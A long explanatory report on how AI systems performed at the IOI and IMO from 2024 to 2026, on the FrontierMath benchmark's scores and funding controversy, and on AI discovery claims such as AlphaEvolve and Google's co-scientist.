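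A month or so later, NVIDIA ran a system on the IOI 2026 problems during the contest in Tashkent, under the students' limits on time, submissions and internet access. It relied much more on a hand-designed strategy. In each round, the system generated 200 programs per problem, or 1,000 in the fifth and last round, and submitted ten that behaved differently from one another. It then fed the judge's subtask scores and some of the best programs back to the model. The system finished 37 points ahead of the top student, China's Xu Qiwen. Ficek and colleagues believe this was the first time an AI system had beaten the best human score on an IOI problem set.

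This result was unofficial, and IOI staff did not supervise it. Luck also played some part, since scores in five later runs with the standard version of the strategy ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, and the lowest would have lost narrowly to Xu. The strategy mattered a great deal too. With a single attempt per problem, the version of the model used in the contest earned only about 317 points on the previous year's problems, well short of gold. OpenAI had reported in its paper that a strong enough model doesn't need such strategies. NVIDIA's result is consistent with that, since its strategy made up for a weaker model.

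In 2026 no human beat the leading AI system at the IOI or in either AtCoder final. The ICPC scheduled its World Finals for Dubai in November, according to University of Minnesota's *UMN Team Advances to ICPC World Finals in Dubai* (2026), but OpenAI had already earned a perfect score at the previous finals. People's clearest remaining advantage is that they need far less hardware. NVIDIA used up to 760 of its GB300 chips to beat a student working alone, and Ficek and colleagues say the comparison was not on equal resources. Between the two AtCoder finals, however, an agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI beat 804 people in one of the site's regular heuristic contests using only about $1,300 of computation.

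## The International Mathematical Olympiad, 2024 to 2026

IMO contestants write proofs, which people have to mark, whereas a computer can mark a contest program. Each country sends up to six students, who work alone. They get three problems and 4.5 hours on each of two days. Every problem is worth seven points, so the maximum score is 42.

The problems come from algebra, geometry, number theory and combinatorics, which deals with counting and arrangements. Before the 2025 contest, Greg Burnham wrote a guide for Epoch AI on how to interpret the possible AI results. He notes that a student who finds the right answer but cannot prove it gets at most one point. Problems 1 and 4 are usually the easiest, and Problems 3 and 6 the hardest. About one contestant in twelve wins gold. The gold threshold depends on the students' scores that year, so Burnham cared more about which problems a system solved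 than about its medal.

The organisers call their marking process coordination. They fix a marking scheme before the exam, and each country's leaders then go through their students' solutions with the coordinators to settle the marks. Evan Chen, who coaches the American team and has worked as a coordinator, explains the process in *IMO 2024 and 2025* (2025).

### 2024: three days of searching

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes two specialised systems the company tried on the 2024 problems. AlphaGeometry 2 attempted the geometry problem and AlphaProof attempted the rest.

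AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean and learns the same way as AlphaZero, an earlier program that taught itself chess and Go. An unfinished proof is like a position on the board, and a line of Lean code is like a move. A language model suggests moves, Lean rejects the invalid ones, and a search follows the promising ones until nothing is left to prove. Each proof AlphaProof finds becomes training material, so the model gets better at suggesting moves and can attempt harder problems.

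This kind of training needs a huge supply of problems in Lean, and people had written few. Google DeepMind therefore trained a version of its Gemini model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaProof trained on a collection of 80 million formal problems. Bad translations were still useful, because AlphaProof could practise on a false statement by disproving it.

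Even after extensive training, a search may fail on a very hard new problem. During the contest, AlphaProof generated variants of each problem and trained on them and the original until it found a full proof. A stuck student might similarly try easier versions first. The systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on the others.

AlphaGeometry 2 combines a language model with a symbolic engine, a program that uses fixed rules to derive facts about a diagram. When the engine can't reach a proof, the model generates a possible addition to the diagram, usually a point. Problem 4 in 2024 was to prove that two angles add up to 180° in a diagram of a triangle ABC with a circle inside it. AlphaGeometry 2 solved it in 19 seconds. It added a point E on the line from B through the circle's centre, so that angle AEB is 90°. This created many pairs of similar triangles, which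 led to the proof.

That time does not include translating the problems into formal language, which people did by hand and which student contestants don't need. But AlphaProof did have to find the answers to its problems as well as prove them.

Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, and Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected the problems, marked the solutions. The systems got full marks on four problems, including Problem 6, which only five of the 609 students had solved. They got no points on the two combinatorics problems, and their total of 28 was one point short of gold. Gowers was very impressed that a program could find a non-obvious construction, and said it was well beyond what he had thought possible at the time.

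Burnham thought less of the solution to Problem 6. The problem gives a property of a function and asks for a proof that the function must have a second property. People start by proving general facts, such as that the function never takes the same value twice. AlphaProof applied the given property over and over and produced a long case-by-case argument, unlike any of the seven solutions in the organisers' guide. The proof is valid, but Burnham suspected that this approach won't work for most interesting mathematics. It also seems not to work on the two combinatorics problems AlphaProof failed to solve. The three days bothered Burnham much less, since engineers can usually speed up a system that works.

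### 2025: proofs in English

A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both used language models that read the problems and wrote their proofs in English. The models worked within the students' time limits, without tools or internet access. Each solved the first five problems but not the sixth, scoring 35 points, the minimum for gold. Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Chatbots Claim Gold at International Math Olympiad* reports that 67 of the 630 students also won gold, five of them with perfect scores.

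IMO coordinators marked the solutions from Google DeepMind's model, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think. OpenAI had not entered, and had three former medallists mark its model's solutions. The coordinators seem to have marked AI solutions less rigorously than students' solutions. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops, asking coordinators to evaluate solutions on the spot, without the discussions that keep students' marks consistent. The organisers also could not confirm how much computing power the models had used or whether people had helped them, according to Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition*. Both companies published their proofs, as Willison notes, so other mathematicians could at least check the marks.

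The start-up Harmonic solved the same five problems with Lean, so its result does not depend on a marker's judgement. *Aristotle* (2025) describes Harmonic's system, which sketches an informal argument, breaks it into smaller results called lemmas, and searches for a formal proof.

OpenAI's main argument was that it had reached gold with a general-purpose reasoning model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer and harder tasks*, the company said it had not trained the model specifically on IMO tasks, and that the model benefited from advances in reinforcement learning and a lot of test-time compute. AlphaProof, by contrast, can only prove formal statements. If better general methods were enough for gold, they should help with other kinds of work too. But outsiders could not check OpenAI's training data. Willison notes that Google DeepMind's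 team added advice on IMO problems to its model's instructions.

### Burnham's difficulty ratings

A few weeks after the contest, Burnham argued in Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) that little could be learned about progress from the gold medals, because five of the problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve and the sixth was much harder than any it had solved. Burnham relied on Chen's difficulty ratings, which use the scale described in *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)* (2025). A rating of 25 is the centre of that scale and fits a typical Problem 2 or 5, and 50 is the effective maximum.

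| Problem (2025) | Rating | Subject | Burnham's view of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Combinatorics and geometry | One insight cracks it |
| 2 | 20 | Geometry | A grind |
| 3 | 25 | Number theory | Doing the obvious thing works |
| 4 | 15 | Number theory | Straightforward, with many cases |
| 5 | 15 | Algebra | Doing the obvious thing works |
| 6 | 50 | Combinatorics | Very hard, needs creativity and abstraction |

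In May 2025 Google announced that Deep Think could solve a problem rated 30 for difficulty from the American national olympiad. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already available to the public, did fairly well on the 2025 IMO problems. When the MathArena project tested it, the best of its four attempts solved Problem 3 and earned a good part of the marks on Problems 4 and 5. Each attempt was the winner of a knockout tournament among 32 solutions, with the model as judge. AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 in 2024. Since the 2025 IMO had no problems rated between 25 and 50, it could not show whether language models had caught up with AlphaProof.

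Problem 1 was the easiest for people, but none of the public models that MathArena tested solved it. In the problem, n different lines must cover all the points in a triangular array with n points along each side. A line is "sunny" if it is not parallel to any side of the triangle, and the task is to find how many of the lines can be sunny.

When n is 4, the array has ten points, nine of them on the edge of the triangle. A line that does not run along a side meets the edge at most twice, so four such lines would cover at most eight of the nine points. At least one line must therefore run along a side. The same argument works for every larger n, because the edge has 3n − 3 points and the lines would cover at most 2n. Deleting the line along the side, together with its points, leaves the same puzzle one size smaller, with the same number of sunny lines, since the deleted line was not sunny.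 Repeating this reduces the puzzle to n = 3, which has only six points and three lines, and an easy check by hand shows that there can be 0, 1 or 3 sunny lines.

Chen's reference solution needs one sentence for the deletion step. Both companies' models took paragraphs of algebra to reach the same conclusion. Burnham's explanation is that language models lack the spatial intuition to see that a triangle without one of its sides is a smaller triangle, so they have to work it out symbolically, which they can do with enough time to think.

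The models' reasoning on Problem 3 was much like a person's. The problem is about functions f on the positive whole numbers for which f(a) always divides b^a − f(b)^f(a), and the task is to find how large f(n) can be compared with n. Most of the solution comes from trying particular values, especially primes. In the main case, f(r) = 1 for every odd prime r, and one step is to show that no such prime can divide any value f(n). Suppose r divides f(n). Setting a = n and b = r shows that f(n) divides rⁿ − 1, so r must divide it too. But rⁿ − 1 is one less than a multiple of r, a contradiction. OpenAI's model used this argument, written in oddly clipped prose.

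Problem 6 asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025 by 2025 grid so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. The minimum is far below the obvious guess of 4,048, and no language model found it. An OpenAI researcher said that the company's model recognized that it did not have the answer.

Burnham did see an achievement in the models' reliability. They had one submission per problem and wrote five proofs without a logical gap. Earlier models often had most of the right ideas but lost marks for fairly small errors. Mathematicians have well-developed standards for a valid proof, and the models had learned to meet them. Burnham thought this was relevant to any field where people can recognize good work but a program cannot check it. Hsu of OpenAI had made almost the same point about loosely specified work, so the two sides mostly disagreed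 about how hard the mathematics was. Later results also fit Burnham's emphasis on reliability. On a difficulty scale that Epoch AI built from two sets of ratings, public models solved over 95% of contest problems up to level 5, and GPT-5 solved over 67% at levels 6 and 7. Epoch AI attributes the remaining gap to reliability.

The claim that "we didn't learn much" may still be too strong. In his guide before the contest, Burnham gave a 60% chance that a language model would solve three problems, enough for bronze or silver. He gave a 5% chance that one would produce a creative solution or solve Problem 3 or Problem 6. Two models then solved five problems, including Problem 3. Problem 3 was unusually easy that year, as Chen's rating confirms, so the second forecast was unlucky. But the models still did better than Burnham had expected, which is some evidence that they were improving faster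 than he thought.

### 2026: perfect scores

In July 2026 two Chinese companies announced perfect scores of 42 points. RedNote, which runs the social network Xiaohongshu, used dots-note-3.0, and Huawei used a system called Celia. According to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, companies received the problems only after the students had taken the exam and had to submit solutions within a time limit. RedNote said that it had allowed no human intervention and that its solutions went to the IMO organisers for grading. Seven of the 666 students in Shanghai had perfect scores. Richard Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that dots-note-3.0 is the lightest model in its family and that RedNote promised to release it openly.

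Models that anyone could pay to use were doing about as well. Anthropic had Claude Opus 5 write four separate solutions to each problem, without tools. A panel of three other models had to agree that a solution was correct, and it accepted all 24. Human experts then marked one solution to each problem, which Anthropic had picked in advance, and gave each one seven points. This is much better evidence of reliability than a single perfect paper, because a model with a 90% chance of success on each attempt would get all 24 right only about one time in twelve.

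Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026) examined which AI model could earn a gold-medal score for the least money. Cline, which makes a coding tool, gave the IMO problems to eight public models. Two AI graders scored each proof from 0 to 7 without being told which model had written it, and a third settled disagreements.

| Model | Problems 1 to 6 | Total | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 42 | $3.23 |
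| Claude Fable 5 | 7, 7, 6, 7, 7, 7 | 41 | $17.20 |
| Kimi K3 | 7, 4, 7, 7, 7, 3 | 35 | $5.13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7, 4, 3, 7, 7, 2 | 30 | $0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7, 4, 2, 7, 7, 3 | 30 | $0.48 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 7, 2, 3, 7, 7, 4 | 30 | $1.07 |
| GLM 5.2 | 7, 0, 0, 7, 7, 0 | 21 | $2.39 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B A3B | 7, 2, 1, 2, 3, 1 | 16 | $0.23 |
| Median student | 7, 1, 0, 7, 2, 0 | 16 | |

The gold threshold was 29, so three of the cheaper models cleared it by one point. Cline ran every model several times and kept its best score on each problem, and the prices exclude the other attempts. A typical single run of DeepSeek V4 Flash might well miss gold. Scores also depend on the set-up and the grader. The investor Deedy Das ran Kimi K3 on the same problems and reported 42 points, seven more than in Cline's test.

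These results support OpenAI's argument from the year before. Anthropic sells Opus 5 as a general model, and its largest gains over the previous version were in coding, computer use and long office tasks. Cline says DeepSeek V4 Flash had no extra training for olympiads. A company no longer needs to build a system specially for the IMO, as Google DeepMind did in 2024, although these general models were presumably trained on a lot of mathematics.

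### The hard problems of 2026

The 2026 contest was a better test than the one Burnham complained about. Chen's *IMO 2026 Solution Notes* (2026) does not rate the problems' difficulty, but the students' scores are a reasonable substitute. The median score was zero on both Problem 3 and Problem 6. The team in 57th place scored one point out of a possible 42 on each (IMO, 2026).

In Problem 3, two players divide a stick. The first marks up to n points on it, and the second marks up to n more. They cut the stick at all the marks and take turns picking pieces, with the first player starting. The task is to find the largest share of the stick the first player can guarantee, which is 2ⁿ/(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1), or two-thirds if each player has one mark.

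Half of the proof is finding a strategy for the second player. Chen lists as a common failed approach working on the two longest pieces at each step, either halving one or trimming it to match the other. Every version of this approach fails if the first player leaves five pieces in the proportions 12.80, 6.42, 5.35, 4.34 and 2.09.

A better idea is to compare groups of pieces. The first player's marks leave n + 1 pieces, which can form 2ⁿ⁺¹ groups, counting the empty one. Each group's total length is between 0 and 1, so two of the totals must differ by at most 1/(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1). The second player sets aside any pieces that belong to both groups, lines the two groups up side by side, and cuts each wherever the other has a join. The pieces in the two groups now form equal pairs, except for a leftover equal to the difference between the totals. The second player halves the pieces set aside and those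 in neither group, so they form equal pairs too. The players share each pair equally, so the first player's lead is no larger than the leftover. The other half of the proof shows that the first player can secure a lead of 1/(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1) by dividing the stick in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4 and so on.

Problem 6 is about a sequence that starts with any whole number above 1. Each new term is the smallest larger number that shares a prime factor with every earlier term. Starting from 15, the sequence goes 15, 18, 20, 24, 30, 36, 40, 42, 45. These are the multiples of 6, 10 or 15 from 15 onwards, a pattern that repeats every 30. The task is to prove that every such sequence repeats in this way. The main step is to show that only finitely many primes matter. In the example, the factor of 7 in 42 makes no difference, because any number that shares a prime factor with 18 also shares one with 42. Some coordinators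 tried to prove a more abstract version that ignored the order of the whole numbers, but that version is false.

The best models solved both of these problems in 2026. The obvious approach to Problem 3 fails, and it is the kind of combinatorics problem that defeated AlphaProof in 2024. Burnham's 2025 complaint that the problems AI solved were too easy to reveal anything new therefore does not apply to the 2026 results. It is harder to tell from scores whether AI systems solve such problems creatively, which was Burnham's other question, because markers give seven points for any valid proof, however tedious. In 2024, AlphaProof got full marks for a proof that Burnham considered brute force.

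## FrontierMath, from 2% to 94%

In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of math problems much harder than the IMO's. A program marks the answers. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reports that more than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, which typically take a specialist hours or days. Gowers, who had marked AlphaProof's olympiad solutions that summer, read some of the problems and had no idea how to solve them.

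The problems are new and unpublished, so models are less likely to have seen them in training. The answer is usually a large whole number or some other exact mathematical object, and the organisers aim for less than a 1% chance of guessing it. A model can run Python code while it works. It then submits a short program that produces its answer, and a script compares the result with the stored answer, giving no credit for the working.

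Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1 to 3 as ranging from undergraduate problems to problems suited to an advanced graduate student. Tier 4 consists of research-level problems that can take experts weeks, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. The benchmark originally had 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 50 in Tier 4. Epoch AI has published twelve of the problems.

### A polynomial of degree 19

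One of the first sample problems is about a polynomial p whose highest power is x¹⁹. The pairs of numbers x and y for which p(x) = p(y) form a curve on a graph, and the line x = y is always one piece of it. For most polynomials, the rest of the curve is a single piece. The task is to find a polynomial whose curve has at least three pieces, not all of them straight lines. The polynomial must have real coefficients and only odd powers of x, starting with x¹⁹ and ending with −19x. The answer is p(19).

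A rescaled Chebyshev polynomial, from a family that comes up in trigonometry, meets the problem's conditions. It turns 2 cos θ into 2 cos 19θ for every angle θ. So if x = 2 cos θ, then p(y) equals p(x) whenever y = 2 cos(θ + 2πk/19) for some whole number k from 0 to 18. With k = 0 this is the line x = y. The other 18 values of k come in pairs, k and 19 − k, and each pair gives one ellipse. The curve p(x) = p(y) therefore has ten pieces, a line and nine ellipses.

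The answer, p(19), is the twentieth term of a sequence that begins 2, 19, 359, 6,802. Each term after the first two is 19 times the previous term, minus the term before that. The twentieth term is 1,876,572,071,974,094,803,391,179.

Nobody would guess that number, but a full solution also requires proving that no other polynomial qualifies, which takes a theorem about symmetries and depends on 19 being prime. A model that happens to try Chebyshev polynomials can skip the proof and still get credit for the answer.

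### The scores

| When | Model | Score | Problems | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Best of six models | Under 2% | First version | Epoch AI |
| December 2024 | o3, before release | 25% | Possibly an early set of 180 | OpenAI |
| April 2025 | o3, as released | About 10% | 290 from Tiers 1 to 3 | Epoch AI |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 290 from Tiers 1 to 3 | Epoch AI |
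| End of 2025 | Best model | 40% | Probably Tiers 1 to 3 | Reported by Todd |
| September 2026 | Best model | 94% | Probably Tiers 1 to 3, corrected | Reported by Todd |

Todd gives the last two figures without naming a tier or a model. The 40% fits Tiers 1 to 3, since Gemini 3 Pro scored 38% on those tiers but 19% on Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Epoch AI's standard runs accept one answer per problem, though a model may try many ideas before it commits to one. In November 2025 Epoch AI began letting models process up to ten times as much text per problem, because they kept reaching the old limit. Part of the rise during 2025 may therefore come from more test-time compute.

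The problems also changed before the 94% score. In 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that about one problem in twenty contained an error. An AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third. The following month Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original set, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. If errors made a third of the stored answers impossible to match, a perfect solver would have scored about 67% on the old version, and a score of 40% would mean solving roughly 60% of the sound problems. The rise to 94% is still large, but smaller than the raw scores suggest. In October 2025 Burnham judged that less than 70% of FrontierMath was within reach of the models of the time. Faulty problems may partly explain that limit.

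Tier 4 scores rose even faster. On the old version, o3-mini got 4% with one attempt per problem and GPT-5.4 Pro got 38%, according to Ju, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives these scores on the corrected version for September 2026:

| Model | Tier 4, corrected version | Problems solved, if out of 41 |
|---|---|---|
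| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.8% | 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 34 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.2% | 30 |

The company took each model's best result at any effort setting. The corrected Tier 4 has 41 private problems, so GPT-6 Astra seems to have missed just one, and the tier is now close to saturated.

### Who paid for the benchmark

OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, and many of the mathematicians who wrote its problems did not know. The paper first mentioned the company in its fifth version, which thanked OpenAI for its support and appeared on 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced o3. In January 2025 a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, objected that nobody had told contributors who was paying, though they had signed confidentiality agreements and had been instructed not even to email about their problems.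 Its author thought most people had expected the questions to stay private and only Epoch AI to run the test.

Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, replied that the group had made a mistake. The contract had barred it from naming OpenAI until around the launch of o3, and Besiroglu wrote that "we should have negotiated harder". Staff had told some contributors that an AI lab was involved, but not which one.

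Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the problems and their solutions, except for 50 problems for which it would get only the questions, so that Epoch AI could test models independently. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the scores, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. The agreement had never stopped Epoch AI from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor.

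People asked whether OpenAI had trained o3 on the answers. Besiroglu cited a verbal agreement not to do so, and said OpenAI employees had publicly called the benchmark "strongly held out". Some commenters wanted the promise in writing. One contributor doubted that a written promise would help, since outsiders could hardly check whether it was kept and developers often train on test data without noticing.

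Other commenters had a better objection, which applies even if OpenAI kept its promise. A company that can run a benchmark whenever it likes can test many small experimental models on it and keep whatever changes raise the score. Access to the benchmark therefore gave OpenAI a research tool that its competitors lacked.

Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed the 25% was genuine but would not vouch for it before an independent test. When Epoch AI tested the released o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10%. BusinessGhana notes that OpenAI's December results had also included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger scaffold, more test-time compute or different problems. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had since optimised the model for cost and general usefulness, according to Candid.Technology.

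These explanations are enough to account for the gap, although outsiders could not repeat the December run because OpenAI released a different model. Memorisation is a poor explanation, because OpenAI had the solutions to most of the problems Epoch AI used, and a model that had learned them should have done well. Anthropic's 87.8% on Tier 4 is further evidence against memorisation, since Anthropic has no such access to the problems.

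### What a final answer leaves out

Glazer expected o3 to "crush the IMO" because it had scored 25% on FrontierMath. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* argues that people had read too much into the score. The smaller o3-mini got 32% with a Python tool, yet was nowhere near crushing olympiad problems. One likely reason is that the IMO requires proofs.

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, gave another reason in a January 2026 interview with Epoch AI. A person working on a hard problem usually lacks some fact, and needs a lot of reasoning to realise that it might exist and then prove it or look it up. For a model that has already learned the fact from the literature, the same problem mostly tests knowledge. Litt added that the hard part of some problems is understanding a specialist paper well enough to put numbers into its formula, and models can do that.

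Burnham, one of the interviewers, had data that seemed to fit. Each FrontierMath problem is rated for the background knowledge, careful work and creativity it needs. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and GPT-5 both did worse on problems with high ratings for background or careful work, but their results had no relation to the creativity rating. Burnham and Litt thought it more likely that the models were getting round the creative step, though the results could also mean that they handled creative problems as well as routine ones.

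The way people write such problems also limits what the problems can test. A busy mathematician usually sets a problem they already know how to solve, so existing techniques are enough. The AI system also doesn't have to come up with the question. Litt would be more impressed by a system that made an interesting new definition, proposed a good conjecture or built a theory, none of which has a numerical answer.

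Proofs can be tested directly. In October 2026, First Proof (2026) gave AI systems ten research problems with known solutions of at most 12 pages, and thirty experts graded the written answers. GPT-6 Astra solved seven, for a total of $36. ProofCouncil, a scaffold built on the same model, solved nine for $1,888. The reviewers found adequate citations in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions, and the explanations were generally weak.

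### Problems without a known answer

In January 2026, Epoch AI expanded *FrontierMath* with Open Problems, a collection of questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to answer. AI systems had started to solve previously unsolved problems, but it was hard to tell how much the problems mattered or how seriously anyone had tried them. Choosing the problems in advance makes both easier to judge and stops companies from reporting only their successes.

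Every problem comes with a verifier, a program that can check a proposed solution even though nobody has found a correct one yet. Most of the problems are therefore to find a particular object. One was to find a grid of 668 rows and 668 columns, filled with +1 and −1, in which any two rows agree in exactly half the columns. A computer can compare all 222,778 pairs of rows almost instantly, but nobody had found such a grid. In August 2026 an Anthropic researcher reported one and credited three people and Claude. Epoch AI has provisionally marked the problem as solved by AI.

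It is often hard to say what a solution proves. Human Progress reports that the first problem AI solved was a 2019 conjecture that Will Brian and Paul Larson had tried and failed several times to prove. In July, Epoch AI removed it from the benchmark because it decided in hindsight that the problem was not notable enough. Litt had warned that when AI solves a problem, people learn partly that the AI is capable and partly that the problem was easy, and are tempted to count only the second.

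It can also be hard to decide whether people or AI should get credit for a solution. One of the harder problems was to find a polynomial whose roots have a particular pattern of symmetries, called the Mathieu group M23. Litt said in January that mathematicians would need something like a Manhattan Project to solve it. A team working with AI solved it by August, and one member said it would be practically impossible to separate the human reasoning from the AI's. Epoch AI at first credited people, but in September it introduced a "human + AI" label for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI.

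OpenAI is the only company that has bought access to the verifiers, though this time Epoch AI owns the problems. There are no answers to leak, but a verifier lets a company check as many attempts as it can afford.

A second collection, *FrontierMath Erdős* by Adamczewski and Bloom, tested models on 68 open problems of Paul Erdős and required a full proof or disproof in Lean. Each model got one attempt per problem, with $300 to spend and no human help. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3%), and four other models solved none. By late October, people and AI systems had between them solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI, so the low scores partly reflect the small budget. Still, GPT-6 Astra's 3% is far below the 97.6% it had scored on Tier 4.

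### Litt's case for lasting jaggedness

In the January interview, Litt expected AI's mathematical ability to stay jagged, meaning far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. Models were already better than Litt at proving inequalities, where writing code helps. In algebraic geometry, they mostly looked for a similar result in the literature and added a step or two. They could not do anything that takes a person six months. They also could not learn about a new mathematical object by experimenting with it, as people do. Litt worried that each new theory might require training a new model.

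Litt expected AI to settle many minor conjectures within a year, and thought any benchmark of problems a person can do in a few hours would soon saturate. Both forecasts were right. Litt also gave a 25% chance that by early 2030 AI could, on its own, produce papers worthy of the *Annals of Mathematics*, the top journal, for about $100,000 each.

Litt put the chance of anyone proving the Riemann hypothesis within ten years at about 15%, and predicted that AI would solve none of the Millennium Prize Problems autonomously in that time. Less than ten months later, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis (Binder 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*). Because a mathematician took part, the proof does not strictly refute the second forecast, but Litt clearly had not expected AI to contribute so much so soon. Litt had also found models weak in number theory, among other fields. In September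 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had helped prove that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous bound of 240.

The broader claim about jaggedness has held up better. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model solved fewer than one in ten of the roughly 4,000 open problems behind the company's October release. A system can evidently solve some problems that experts had failed to solve for decades and still fail on most of the others.

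In the interview, Litt argued that AI's difficulties in mathematics, such as with long projects, learning and the occasional need for creativity, also hold it back in every other kind of valuable work. If that is right, the proofs of 2026 are good evidence that AI will soon do much better at other jobs. Litt granted that it might be wrong, in which case AI could progress faster in mathematics than in everything else. So far mathematics has been somewhat ahead of programming, at least at OpenAI. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch's combined index of mathematics benchmarks in September 2026, but was still behind Claude Fable 5.1 on the software engineering index.

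## Claims of scientific discovery in 2025

A script can mark an answer to a FrontierMath problem in seconds, but most scientific questions have no such check. A biologist may need months in the laboratory to test a new idea about a disease. In 2025 several companies announced that AI had begun to make discoveries of this harder kind, and many people concluded that AI would soon do research by itself. That would be strong evidence for the argument that AGI is near, because research requires much more than solving set problems.

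### AlphaEvolve

In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that works only on problems where a computer can score every attempt. Of the year's announcements, this was the closest to the contest results. The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple program that solves it badly, and an evaluator program that scores solutions.

AlphaEvolve then runs a loop that imitates natural selection, as *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains. It keeps a population of programs. A language model modifies some of the better ones, the evaluator scores the new versions, and the best join the population. If the system kept only the top scorers, the population would soon consist of near-copies of one program. It therefore also preserves variety, for example by keeping programs of different lengths and complexity, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize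 Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026).

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a faster way to multiply two 4×4 matrices, which are square grids of numbers. Each of the 16 entries in the answer is a sum of four products, so the ordinary method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix can be treated as a 2×2 matrix of 2×2 matrices, so applying Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers. It did this by evolving a program that searches for multiplication formulas, and the evaluator scored each version by how few multiplications its formulas needed. Anyone can check the result by multiplying out the 48 products.

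Shmuel Winograd's 1968 method already used 48 multiplications when the entries were ordinary numbers, with two for each of the 16 entries and two for each of the four rows and four columns. But it assumes that a × b equals b × a, which is not generally true of matrices, so it fails when the entries are themselves matrices. AlphaEvolve's method does not need that assumption, so programmers can split a large matrix into blocks and apply the method repeatedly. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, this takes about 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method. Within weeks, the mathematicians Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic had a version with 48 multiplications that did not need complex numbers.

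The discovery was real but small, and people had done preparatory work for it. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes specialists who spent many months working out which constraints and scoring rules would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. They often realised what they had left out only after seeing the results. Since the announcement, others have reproduced the approach. The open-source system in *CodeEvolve* (2025) matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmark problems. Engineers have also used AlphaEvolve to optimise software that computes on encrypted data without decrypting it.

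### Google's co-scientist

In February 2025 Google presented its "AI co-scientist", which proposes hypotheses. A user describes a research goal in a few sentences and can attach papers. The system searches the internet and returns a report that can be tens or hundreds of pages long, according to Nature.

Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) describes a group of agents based on the Gemini model. One agent proposes hypotheses and another reviews them for errors and novelty. A third runs a tournament in which pairs of hypotheses compete through simulated debates and gain or lose rating points, as in chess. Another agent combines and refines the winners, which then re-enter the tournament. This resembles AlphaEvolve's loop, except that the score comes from a language model's opinion, so a false hypothesis can win.

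Google tested the system on three biological problems. In the first, it proposed existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Some of them inhibited tumour cells in laboratory tests at concentrations that doctors could use in patients. The result is useful, but many substances that stop cancer cells in a dish fail in people.

The second problem was liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. In *Can Google's new research assistant AI give scientists 'superpowers'?*, Steven O'Reilly of the biotech company Alcyomics objected that the proposed drugs were already well known to work against fibrosis. Gary Peltz of Stanford, who ran the tests, replied that two of the system's three drugs had shown promise on small lumps of lab-grown human liver tissue. Neither of the two drugs Peltz had picked did, although the literature contained more evidence for them. This reply is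 fair, but five drugs is a very small sample. If two of the five work, both will be among the system's three about 30% of the time by chance.

The third test attracted the most attention. Some pieces of bacterial DNA carry the genes for a protein shell, in which they travel between bacteria. The shell needs a tail to enter a new bacterium, and each kind of tail fits only a narrow range of bacteria. Yet these pieces of DNA turn up in many species. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had discovered that this happens because the shells attach to tails from different phages, the viruses that infect bacteria.

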